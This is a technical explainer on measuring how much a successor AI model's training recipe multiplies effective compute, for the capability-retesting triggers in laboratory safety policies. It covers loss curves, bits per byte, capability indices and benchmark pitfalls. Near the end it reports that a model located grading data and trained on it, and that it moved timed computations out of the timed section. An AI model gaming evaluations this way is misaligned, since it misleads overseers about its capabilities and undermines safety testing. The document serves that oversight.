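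The fitted curves implied that the transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many at 7 billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The 95% intervals were wide, 0.9 to 3.5 at 7 billion parameters and 0.7 to 5.8 at 70 billion, so the ladder alone could not rule out a loss of efficiency.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 240 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. It matched the loss of the comparable transformer, Olmo 3 7B, on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of 1.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it needed 49% fewer tokens, a gain of 2.0. These gains agree only approximately with the forecast of 1.7, which was for an easier loss level averaged over 11 kinds of text. The two large runs also differed in a few settings.

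A second fit to the same ladders would have given a different forecast. To get narrower intervals, Merrill and colleagues also fixed the exponents at 0.22 for every architecture but let each have its own loss floor. On this fit, the hybrid learned more from each token but had a floor about 0.03 higher. Its saving at 7 billion parameters therefore falls from a factor of about 1.5 at a loss of 2.47 to roughly nothing at 2.17, the loss that Olmo 3 7B reached. The small runs were thus compatible with either a growing gain or a disappearing one, and only the large run showed that a substantial gain remained.

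A small percentage error in predicted loss can correspond to a much larger percentage error in compute. The ladders predicted the losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.28%, which corresponds to about 10% in compute on the fitted transformer curve. For the largest transformer, Olmo 3 32B, the error was 1.7%, and the model reached the loss that the curve predicted for about twice its compute.

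### Checks for a laboratory

1. Report m at every rung, with intervals. If the new exponent is 0.105, the running example gives 1.47, 1.65, 1.86 and 2.08 from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, a trend that a single average would hide. The report should also give K at full size under a constant gain and under the fitted trend, here 3.7 and 6.1.

2. Add a rung much closer to full size. One run of each recipe at 10^23 FLOP costs 1% of the successor's training compute. With the noise assumed earlier and equal exponents, it narrows the interval for K from 2.6–5.4 to 2.8–4.9. Adding the finished baseline to the old ladder narrows it to 2.9–4.7. The laboratory should freeze both fits before these runs, as the researchers behind *ArchSpace* (2026) did when they tested their loss predictions at up to ten times their largest fitted budget. It should also search for the best learning rate near the predicted one,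 since their predictions missed the best measured rate by an average of 23% for one model design and 35% for another.

3. Compare the finished successor with its predicted loss. An exponent of 0.100 predicts 1.875 and an exponent of 0.105 predicts 1.866, a difference about five times the assumed noise. The baseline's own loss helps to interpret a miss. If the baseline lies on the old curve and only the successor beats its prediction, the gain has probably grown. If both models miss in the same direction, the floor is a likelier cause. When the successor does worse than predicted, K should reflect the measured loss, even if the cause was a fault in training. The result arrives only at the end of the run, so a laboratory that has to schedule an assessment in advance must rely on the other two checks.

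## Matching models on held-out loss

Once the successor has been trained, a laboratory can locate its held-out loss on the old recipe's curve instead of estimating a recipe multiplier. K then reflects whatever happened in the full-size run, but any error in extrapolating the old curve also becomes an error in K.

### Inverting the old curve

In the running example the old recipe's curve is L(C) = 1.70 + 0.50 × C^(−0.10), with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. Solving for C gives

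C = (0.50 / (L − 1.70))^10.

The successor's measured loss is 1.8746, so its reducible loss is 0.1746. Dividing 0.50 by 0.1746 gives 2.864, and the tenth power of that is about 37,100. The old recipe would therefore need 3.71 × 10^25 FLOP to match the successor. The baseline took 10^25 FLOP, so K is 3.7.

The laboratory should keep the fourth decimal, since rounding the loss to 1.875 lowers K to 3.6.

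The baseline may not lie on its recipe's curve. Suppose its measured loss is 1.903 instead of the predicted 1.899. On the curve, that loss corresponds to only 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, although the baseline was trained with 10^25. If the floor is right, the laboratory should shift the curve along the compute axis until it passes through the baseline, which raises K from 3.7 to 4.5. The shifted curve fits the definition better because K describes a scaled-up version of the model that the laboratory assessed.

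### Converting to bits per byte

If the successor's tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict and the loss per token rises, even if the model is better. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. *Byte Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read raw bytes, gives the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2).

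Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose the assessed model's tokens average 4.0 bytes and the successor's 4.3.

| | Assessed model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Loss per token | 1.899 | 2.015 |
| Bits per token | 2.740 | 2.907 |
| Bits per byte | 0.6849 | 0.6761 |

Looking up 2.015 on the old per-token curve would give a K of 0.01. To use bits per byte, the laboratory divides the curve's floor and height by 4.0 × ln 2 and keeps the exponent unchanged. The floor becomes 0.6131, and K is (0.0718 / 0.0630)^10, which is again 3.7. An error of 0.001 bits per byte in the successor's loss changes this K by about 17%.

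The token lengths in the example are realistic. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) reports average token lengths on mixed text ranging from 4.04 bytes for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.37 bytes for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer in other ways. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. The results for two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte because one encodes common text in fewer tokens. Although the models were untrained, their tokenizers had been built from data.

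Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 trained models that shared a network design and training documents but had different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a strong link would give a correlation close to −1. Some of this weakness is expected because the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeat runs. But on multiple-choice tests, they traced most of the difference in bits per byte to how likely a model was to give any of the listed answers, which doesn't affect which answer it prefers.

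A laboratory that changes its tokenizer could retrain a few of the old ladder's small models with the new tokenizer. If this change alone lowers the old recipe's bits per byte by 0.001, some of the successor's apparent lead may come from the tokenizer rather than from greater ability.

### Making the test fair

The test text must be absent from both models' training data, because even a little leakage distorts K. If the successor has memorized 0.1% of the test tokens, so that its loss on them is close to zero, its average loss falls by 0.0019 and K rises from 3.7 to 4.1. If the leaked text is in the old recipe's data instead, K is too low.

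In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a test set from code repositories created between May and November 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they were testing, and removed near-duplicates of older code. They filtered the files with fixed rules because a language model used as the filter could favor text that resembles its own family's output.

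Text written after both models' training cutoffs biases the comparison toward the successor, because it is closer in time to the successor's training data. The successor may predict new names and software versions better without being more capable. A laboratory can check for this by scoring both models on some older private text that neither has seen.

Both models must also be tested with the same amount of preceding text. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the length of their test samples from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the loss of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 2.868 to 2.815 bits per token. They call the effect negligible compared with the differences between models, but it changes K greatly. The drop is 0.037 in the units of the running example, and a successor tested on the longer samples but compared with an old curve from the shorter ones would get a K of about 39.

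Cutting samples at a fixed number of bytes solves this better than cutting them at a fixed number of tokens, because 1,024 tokens cover 7.5% more text with the successor's tokenizer than with the baseline's. For long documents, Xuyang and colleagues slide a window over the text in steps of a quarter of its length. After the first window, they count only the predictions for the newest quarter, so each of those tokens has at least three quarters of a window before it. The laboratory should use one window length for both models and their ladders. A second comparison with a longer window can measure any improvement in how the new recipe uses long documents.

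Document separators, spacing and any start marker should match too. Text added purely for formatting should not count towards the loss, since it can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the content. The sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it generates text, has to stay at 1. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, setting it to 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's loss from 2.868 to 3.169 bits per token.

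### Which text to use, and how to weight it

Researchers often evaluate general language modeling on a broad mixture of text. The validation set in *Byte Language Models*, for example, has 18,523 documents from sources including web pages, books, research papers, Reddit and code. A rule for when to retest a model has a narrower purpose, so Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of coding, science and similar datasets under version 2.2 of its policy. The policy did not specify the weights.

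The choice of text matters most when the training data have changed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on one body of text generally predicts its loss on another through a simple formula, a shifted power law, and that the training data determine the formula. If the old and new recipes share a formula, K is the same on both texts, because models from the two recipes that have equal loss on one text also have equal loss on the other. New data can change the formula, so that the new recipe is, for example, far ahead on code but only slightly ahead on science.

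Suppose that the old curve has an exponent of 0.10 on both kinds of text.

| Test text | Baseline's reducible loss (bits per byte) | Successor's reducible loss (bits per byte) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.0500 | 0.0418 | 6.0 |
| Science | 0.0800 | 0.0722 | 2.8 |

The laboratory can average the losses and invert one curve for the mixture, or find K for each text and take a weighted geometric mean.

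| Weight on code / science | K from the averaged loss | Average of the separate Ks |
|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% / 50% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 25% / 75% | 3.2 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, the two methods fall on opposite sides of a fourfold trigger. Science has more reducible loss than code, so it affects the averaged loss more than its nominal weight would imply. Finding K separately for each text avoids this and also shows the 6.0 on code, which is lost in any average. A model that is dangerous in only one field is still dangerous, so a cautious policy would apply the trigger to the highest of the separate values. Whatever the rule, the laboratory should fix the texts and weights before it sees the successor's losses.

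### Domain loss as a predictor of ability

This assumes that a model that predicts code better also codes better. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly linear relationship between models' average benchmark scores and their bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte. Xuyang and colleagues tested newer coding models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on a wider range of tasks. They found that the relationship was linear in the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself, with a correlation of −0.956.

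Loss on the few passages that decide whether a task succeeds may be even more informative. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied this at Nvidia in *Before They Can Solve*, using coding agents, which are models that work through a software task in many steps. In successful runs by strong models, they reran each task's tests after every code change to find the step where the tests first passed. Then they measured how well ten pretrained models predicted that step, given everything before it.

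The resulting ranking closely matched how the same models scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, after fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.964, compared with 0.915 when Yu and colleagues scored every step. With only ten models, that improvement comes from correcting the order of two pairs, so it is weak evidence for scoring only the decisive step. The pretrained models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, predicted the SWE-bench results far less well, with a correlation of −0.394.

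A simpler version of the same idea is to measure a model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers improved decisions from small experiments on 90% of benchmarks and reduced scaling-law errors on 73%. The improvement was greatest on tasks that small models cannot do at all. Dangerous tasks are often like this, so a ladder's scores on them may stay at zero while its loss on expert answers is already falling.

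Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the probability that models assigned to worked solutions of school mathematics problems to predict how often the models solved them. The constants in their formula were stable when they fitted it to models with as little as about 1/100,000 of the largest model's compute. The constants in a formula that used compute alone were stable only when the models were within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest model's compute, but its forecasts for the largest model were about as accurate.

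Averaging loss over all tokens can hide much of the useful information. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each token. The method cut the squared error of predicted scores from 0.024 to 0.0015 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks levels off or even worsens as models grow and their average loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls the link between pretraining loss and task performance "far from absolute".

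These studies support including expert answers to relevant tasks in the test text, alongside ordinary code and papers. They give less support to the exact value of K, because a correlation across models can be high even if two recipes with the same loss differ somewhat in ability. Near a trigger, a small difference in ability is enough to change the decision.

### Measuring a model during training

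A laboratory may need to know K before the training run ends. For example, Anthropic set a limit of K = 1 for models trained before better security was ready, and planned to monitor those models during pretraining and pause any run that reached the limit.

Matching on loss underestimates K in the middle of a run because the learning rate is still high. Lowering it towards the end sharply reduces the loss, so an unfinished model looks worse than one that has finished training on the same amount of compute. Suppose the successor is halfway through, at 10^25 FLOP. A finished run with that much compute would have a loss of 1.887 and a K of 1.86. If the high learning rate adds 0.03 to the loss, K comes out at 0.4, and a rule to pause when K reaches 1 would fail to stop the run.

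The most direct remedy is a decay branch. The laboratory copies the current checkpoint (a saved state of the model), trains the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to near zero, and measures the copy's loss. The main run continues from the original checkpoint.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) supports this for runs that hold the learning rate constant until a final decay. Spending the last 10% to 20% of the steps on the decay matched or beat the usual gradual schedule, and in one long run 5% was nearly enough. At the successor's halfway point, a 10% decay branch would take 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the whole run. If the recipe switches to better data near the end, the branch should use that data too. For example, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a switch to mostly high-quality text after 80% of the training tokens.

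Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints takes less compute because it needs no extra training. Nvidia did this while training Nemotron 3 Super, and the averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than single checkpoints on an average of 12 benchmarks. Nvidia estimated that decay branches could have taken about 16% of the pretraining compute. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that averaged checkpoints performed about as well as models with a decayed learning rate. But the 2024 study of training durations compared losses instead of benchmark scores and found that averaging closed only part of the gap. An estimate of K based on an averaged model's loss is therefore best treated as a lower bound.

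A laboratory can also compare models at matched checkpoints. It saves each old-recipe model halfway through its schedule, fits a separate curve to those losses, and looks up the successor's halfway loss on that curve. *ZEMA* (2026), which tests a new optimizer, relies on the same principle. Its two optimizers share a learning-rate schedule, so their losses can be compared with each other at each checkpoint, but not with the losses of finished runs. The method fails if the new recipe has a different schedule or gains more from the final decay, as it may with a new optimizer.

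### Why fine-tuned chat models don't work

The laboratory has to measure loss on the pretrained model, before fine-tuning turns it into a chat assistant. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained versions on nine collections of text. The chat models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. They predicted text worse than the pretrained models in every category, including conversations with chat assistants. Further training the chat models on training text from the same collections did not close the gap.

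The likely reason is that fine-tuning concentrates a model's probabilities on the kind of response the model itself would write. This helps it produce a coherent answer, but it also lowers the probability the model assigns to text written by others.

The effect can overwhelm any real difference between recipes. Yuan and colleagues report an efficiency index for the pretrained and chat versions of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model. Converted back into loss, their figures imply that the chat version's loss is about 0.59 bits per token higher. If the successor's loss rose by as much, its K would be about 0.00002. Comparing two chat models doesn't fix this, because fine-tuning can raise their losses by different amounts. In the same study, newer and more elaborate fine-tuning methods raised loss more.

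Outsiders often cannot make the comparison because they lack access to the pretrained model. For example, OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models without the pretrained versions, and Microsoft did the same with Phi-4.

Developers now also mix instruction-style examples into pretraining itself, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super. Yuan and colleagues could test the effect in only one case, by comparing versions of Seed-OSS pretrained with and without such data. The data improved some benchmark scores but barely changed the index on ordinary text. Held-out loss can therefore miss gains from instruction data even when developers measure the loss before fine-tuning.

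## Matching models on benchmark scores

A laboratory can run benchmarks on the finished model, so the scores reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But a five-point gain on a mathematics test may correspond to a twofold or tenfold increase in training compute, depending on how quickly the old recipe's scores rise with scale. A laboratory can find how much compute a gain represents by comparing pairs of models directly, or by combining many benchmarks into a capability index and measuring how the index rises with compute.

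### Bracketing with pairs of models

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much training compute various techniques were worth, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or teaching it to use a calculator. They used published results instead of running large experiments, looking for cases where a smaller model with the technique outscored a larger model without it, preferably where both models had the same architecture and training method. If the larger model took 20 times the compute, the technique was worth at least a factor of 20, because without it the smaller model would have needed more than 20 times its compute to do as well.

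If a model trained with the old recipe and 20 times the compute outscores the improved one, the technique is worth less than a 20-fold increase in compute. This upper bound and the lower bound both assume that the old recipe's scores rise steadily with compute.

For a successor that beats an old-recipe model trained with C_low FLOP and loses to one trained with C_high, the bracket is

C_low / C_baseline < K < C_high / C_baseline.

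The successor's own training compute doesn't appear. Dividing C_low and C_high by it instead gives a bracket for m.

Minerva, one of the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, has bounds of both kinds. It is a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. All the PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their sizes is also the ratio of their compute.

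| Benchmark | Result | Bound on the gain | Estimate from a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B | above 67 | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B | above 67 | 67 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | Minerva 62B fell just short of PaLM 540B | below 9 | 5 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | Minerva 62B fell just short of PaLM 540B | below 9 | 5 |

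The estimates in the last column come from fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. PaLM improved so slowly on MATH that the line has to be extended far beyond the largest PaLM model's compute to reach Minerva's score. The bound of 67 is less precise but doesn't depend on the fitted line.

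The gaps between the old models limit how narrow a bracket can be. PaLM came in sizes roughly eight or nine times apart, so its brackets are too wide to be useful for a fourfold trigger. The problem is worse for a laboratory, because its baseline is usually the largest model it trained with the old recipe. In the running example, the successor beats the baseline, which proves only that K is above 1. Testing the trigger directly would require an old-recipe model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the successor's compute.

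It takes less compute to reverse the comparison and find how small a new-recipe model can be and still beat the baseline. In the running example, K is above 4 if m is above 2, and m is above 2 if a new-recipe model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP outscores the baseline. Training that model takes a quarter of the successor's compute. It would narrowly lose, because m is 1.86. However, this test measures m at the baseline's level of performance, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the two directions of comparison give different answers when a gain changes with scale.

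A narrow win or loss may also be due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions where two models each answer about half correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3 percentage points, or somewhat less if they tend to get the same questions right, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark. This is the right choice if every ratio is a reliable lower bound, but when scores are noisy, it tends to select a ratio that chance has inflated.

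A badly trained comparison family also distorts the bracket. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters but only 780 billion training tokens, so it did worse than a well-balanced model with the same compute would have. Beating it therefore showed a smaller gain in effective compute than the ratio of compute suggests. When Davidson and colleagues used PaLM, step-by-step prompting appeared equivalent to multiplying compute by 9 or more on several benchmarks. When they used a later Anthropic family, which they expected to be less undertrained, seven of eight benchmarks gave factors between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the method failed.

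### How a capability index works

A capability index uses all the available scores at once. The one from Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, adapts item response theory, a method for scoring school and university tests when different students have answered different questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, on the same scale. The expected score is

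score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (θ − d))),

where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If a benchmark has d = 2.0 and s = 5, a model with an ability of 1.8 gets 27%, one with 2.2 gets 73% and one with 3.0 gets 99%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program starts every ability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were scored on both of their benchmarks. This requires overlapping scores, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

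The scale is arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-4.5's is 2.09.

Using one number per model misses differences in what models are good at. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models tend to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. A laboratory worried about cyberattacks could fit the index to relevant benchmarks only, or give them more weight. It would have to choose the weights deliberately,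 because the method's default weights are arbitrary. For example, splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately roughly doubles its influence.

### From ability to compute

Within a family of models trained by one recipe, ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ = k × ln(C) + b.

Here k is the gain in ability for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the recipe. (The small k is unrelated to the multiple K.) Raising the baseline's ability to the successor's level with the old recipe means moving along this line, so

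K = e^((θ_new − θ_baseline) / k).

If the two models have the same training compute, their compute ratio is 1 and the same formula gives m. Of the two recipes' slopes, only the old one's affects K, so the estimate still works if the new recipe's slope is different. However, the old recipe's line has to stay straight beyond the baseline.

The average slope across three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. For this estimate, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, whose final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind them. They then used each slope and the yearly gain in ability at fixed compute to calculate how fast recipes were improving. The resulting rates are values of m for a year of progress, so they can be used to check the formula.

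| Family | k | Yearly gain in ability at fixed compute | Formula | Published figure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 28 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The mismatch in the last row is probably due to rounding. A slope of 0.124 and a gain of 0.395 would give 24, which rounds to 20 at one significant figure. The published intervals include uncertainty in the yearly trend but not in each family's slope, which was estimated from only four models. The real uncertainty is closer to the range across the families, from 1 to 50.

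Ho and colleagues don't know why the slope for LLaMA 3.1 is so low, and they trust it less than the others, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. The choice of slope changes K a great deal. Suppose the baseline in the running example has an ability of 2.30 and the successor 2.52.

| Source of the slope | k | K for a gain of 0.22 | Gain that corresponds to K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.17 |
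| Average of three families | 0.168 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7 | 0.30 |

The last row uses a line fitted to every model with a compute estimate, whatever its recipe. Pooling gives far more data, but it makes the slope too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope includes the gains from both. This makes K too low, and a retesting rule could then miss a model that needs retesting.

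A laboratory can measure the slope on its own old recipe, but the result is rough even with good data. With four old models spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, and random errors of 0.05 in each ability, the standard error of the slope k is about 0.015. A true slope of 0.168 could therefore easily be measured as 0.153 or 0.183, giving a K of 4.2 or 3.3. The two abilities being compared also have errors, and an error of 0.05 in the difference between them changes K by a factor of about 1.35.

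Anthropic stated in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the fourfold trigger. On the index, Claude 3 Opus has an ability of 1.67 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. The average slope turns this gap into a K of 2.3, and the three families' slopes give 2.0 to 3.2, so the public scores agree with Anthropic's statement. A revised model released in October under the same name has an ability of 1.97, which raises K over Claude 3 Opus to about 6, or 4.5 to 12 across the families. This doesn't show that Anthropic missed a required test, because the right baseline is the last fully assessed model, and Meta's slopes may not fit Anthropic's recipe.

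Ho and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a slope, which was to look for later models that reached the same band of ability with less compute. The estimated reductions in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They varied this much partly because each band was 0.3 wide. At the average slope, two models at opposite ends of a band differ sixfold in effective compute, but the method treats them as equally capable.

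### Anthropic's index

Anthropic began using a version of this index with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a fit to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public index.

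Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was very uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The refits show how much the score depends on which of these benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with a harder set. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

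To find out whether its progress was speeding up, Anthropic plotted the best score of each record-setting model against release date, fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three breakpoints. Based on interviews with staff, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.

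This ratio compares two rates of progress over time, not two models as the effective-compute multiple K does, so a value of 4.3 does not show that a model has exceeded a fourfold trigger. Suppose a laboratory's index has been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model arrives three months after the last one with a gain of 7 points. The later slope is 28 points a year, and the ratio is 2. If the laboratory holds the same model back for another three months, the ratio falls to 1, but K does not change.

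A test for acceleration can also easily give a false positive. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

Anthropic kept a section on the index in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards, used largely the same method. But Anthropic now described the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend upwards, because later models had improved at about the old pace from a higher starting point. A single jump matters as much for a retesting rule as a lasting acceleration, because it would give Mythos Preview a high K over its predecessor whatever happened to the trend afterwards.

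| Model | Index score, September 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Anthropic sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 but doesn't publish how many points a given increase in compute adds, so outsiders can't convert these scores into K. Even with that figure, the wide intervals would make the conversion hard. If a fourfold increase added 5 points, the interval for Mythos 5.1 alone would span a 20-fold range of effective compute.

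The overlap between the intervals somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the scores of two models tested on many of the same benchmarks share many of the same errors. A laboratory should subtract the baseline's score from the successor's within each refit and take the interval of the differences. The intervals also reach about twice as far above each score as below it, as one would expect when few benchmarks are hard enough to rule out a much higher ability. This matters because a retesting rule is meant to catch a high K.

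Both scores have to come from the same fit, because Anthropic refits the whole index each time it adds new results, which changes old scores. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5 at Opus 5's release in July. In September, the scores were 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards. Both scores fell by about 1.5 points, but the gap between them hardly changed, from 1.1 to 1.3. Subtracting the older model's July score from the newer model's September score would have made the newer model look weaker than it was.

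### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Scores then say little about ability, because the curve that links them is almost flat at the top. On a benchmark with s = 5, and with the average slope of 0.168, one more percentage point corresponds to very different amounts of compute:

| Rise in score | Factor in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.05 |
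| 95% to 96% | 1.3 |
| 98% to 99% | 2.3 |

The formula gives an infinite ability for a score of 100%. The program of Ho and colleagues avoids this with a small penalty on extreme values, but the estimate then depends more on the penalty than on the data. A perfect score therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. Mythos Preview, for instance, solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic used, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. Mythos Preview also beat the top human thresholds on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer help show that a model was below the level of concern.

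Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because the answer key contains mistakes. If 4% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, and the formula counts the missing 4% as room to improve. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor above 0%, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

Replacing an old benchmark with a much harder one doesn't immediately solve the problem, because almost every model may score near zero, on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The most useful benchmarks for estimating K are those on which both the baseline and the successor score in the middle of the range. If a laboratory finds only a few such benchmarks, its estimate of K is probably too low, particularly if the successor scored near the top on all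 the others.

### Contamination and training for the test

Leaked test questions distort K just as leaked text does in a comparison of losses. Suppose the successor would score 60% on a benchmark without leakage, but a tenth of the questions leaked into its training data and it now answers all of those correctly, which raises its score to 64%. With the same slopes as before, the extra four points correspond to a factor of 1.22 in effective compute, so this benchmark gives a K of 4.5 instead of 3.7.

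Developers can also raise scores without any leak, by training on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. When METR tested Mythos 5.1, the model did markedly better than earlier Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model under a fixed budget, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for tasks of this kind. METR found no comparable improvement on the tests that relied most on judgement and open-ended reasoning, where the model was still below expert level.

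Ho and colleagues looked for this effect across the industry. They divided recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had published at least one score and those on which none had, then estimated each model's ability separately on the two groups. Estimated abilities were 0.12 higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the result wasn't statistically significant. But an effect of that size would still matter for estimates of K, because at the average slope, a boost of 0.12 to the successor alone would double its multiple. A laboratory can run the same comparison on its own two models, with private benchmarks as the second group.

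Another problem is that capable models have cheated during the test itself. In one of its research tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had located the grading data and trained its forecasting model on it. In another task, scored on a program's speed, Mythos Preview moved the slow calculations outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check every run with a maximum score. Without that check, a tendency to cheat would have looked like a gain in effective compute.

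### Prompts, tools and thinking time

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the laboratory runs it. GPT-3 did better when the prompt included solved examples, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that this improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2 on two benchmarks and by more than 26 on a third. Allowing more attempts also helps. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, beat a version with 100 times the training compute when it generated a million candidate programs per problem instead of a thousand.

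A scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and organizes its work into steps, can reverse the ranking of two models. In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved 190-fold. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Comparing that result with Mythos Preview's standard-scaffold result would have shown no progress, while giving the better scaffold only to Mythos Preview would presumably have exaggerated the progress.

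Recent models also reason before they answer, and their scores depend on how many tokens of reasoning the tester allows. On Ho and colleagues' index, Claude Opus 4 is only 0.04 ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which corresponds to a K of about 1.3. But the Opus 4 score used a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, while the Sonnet score used 64,000. The gap would probably be wider at equal limits.

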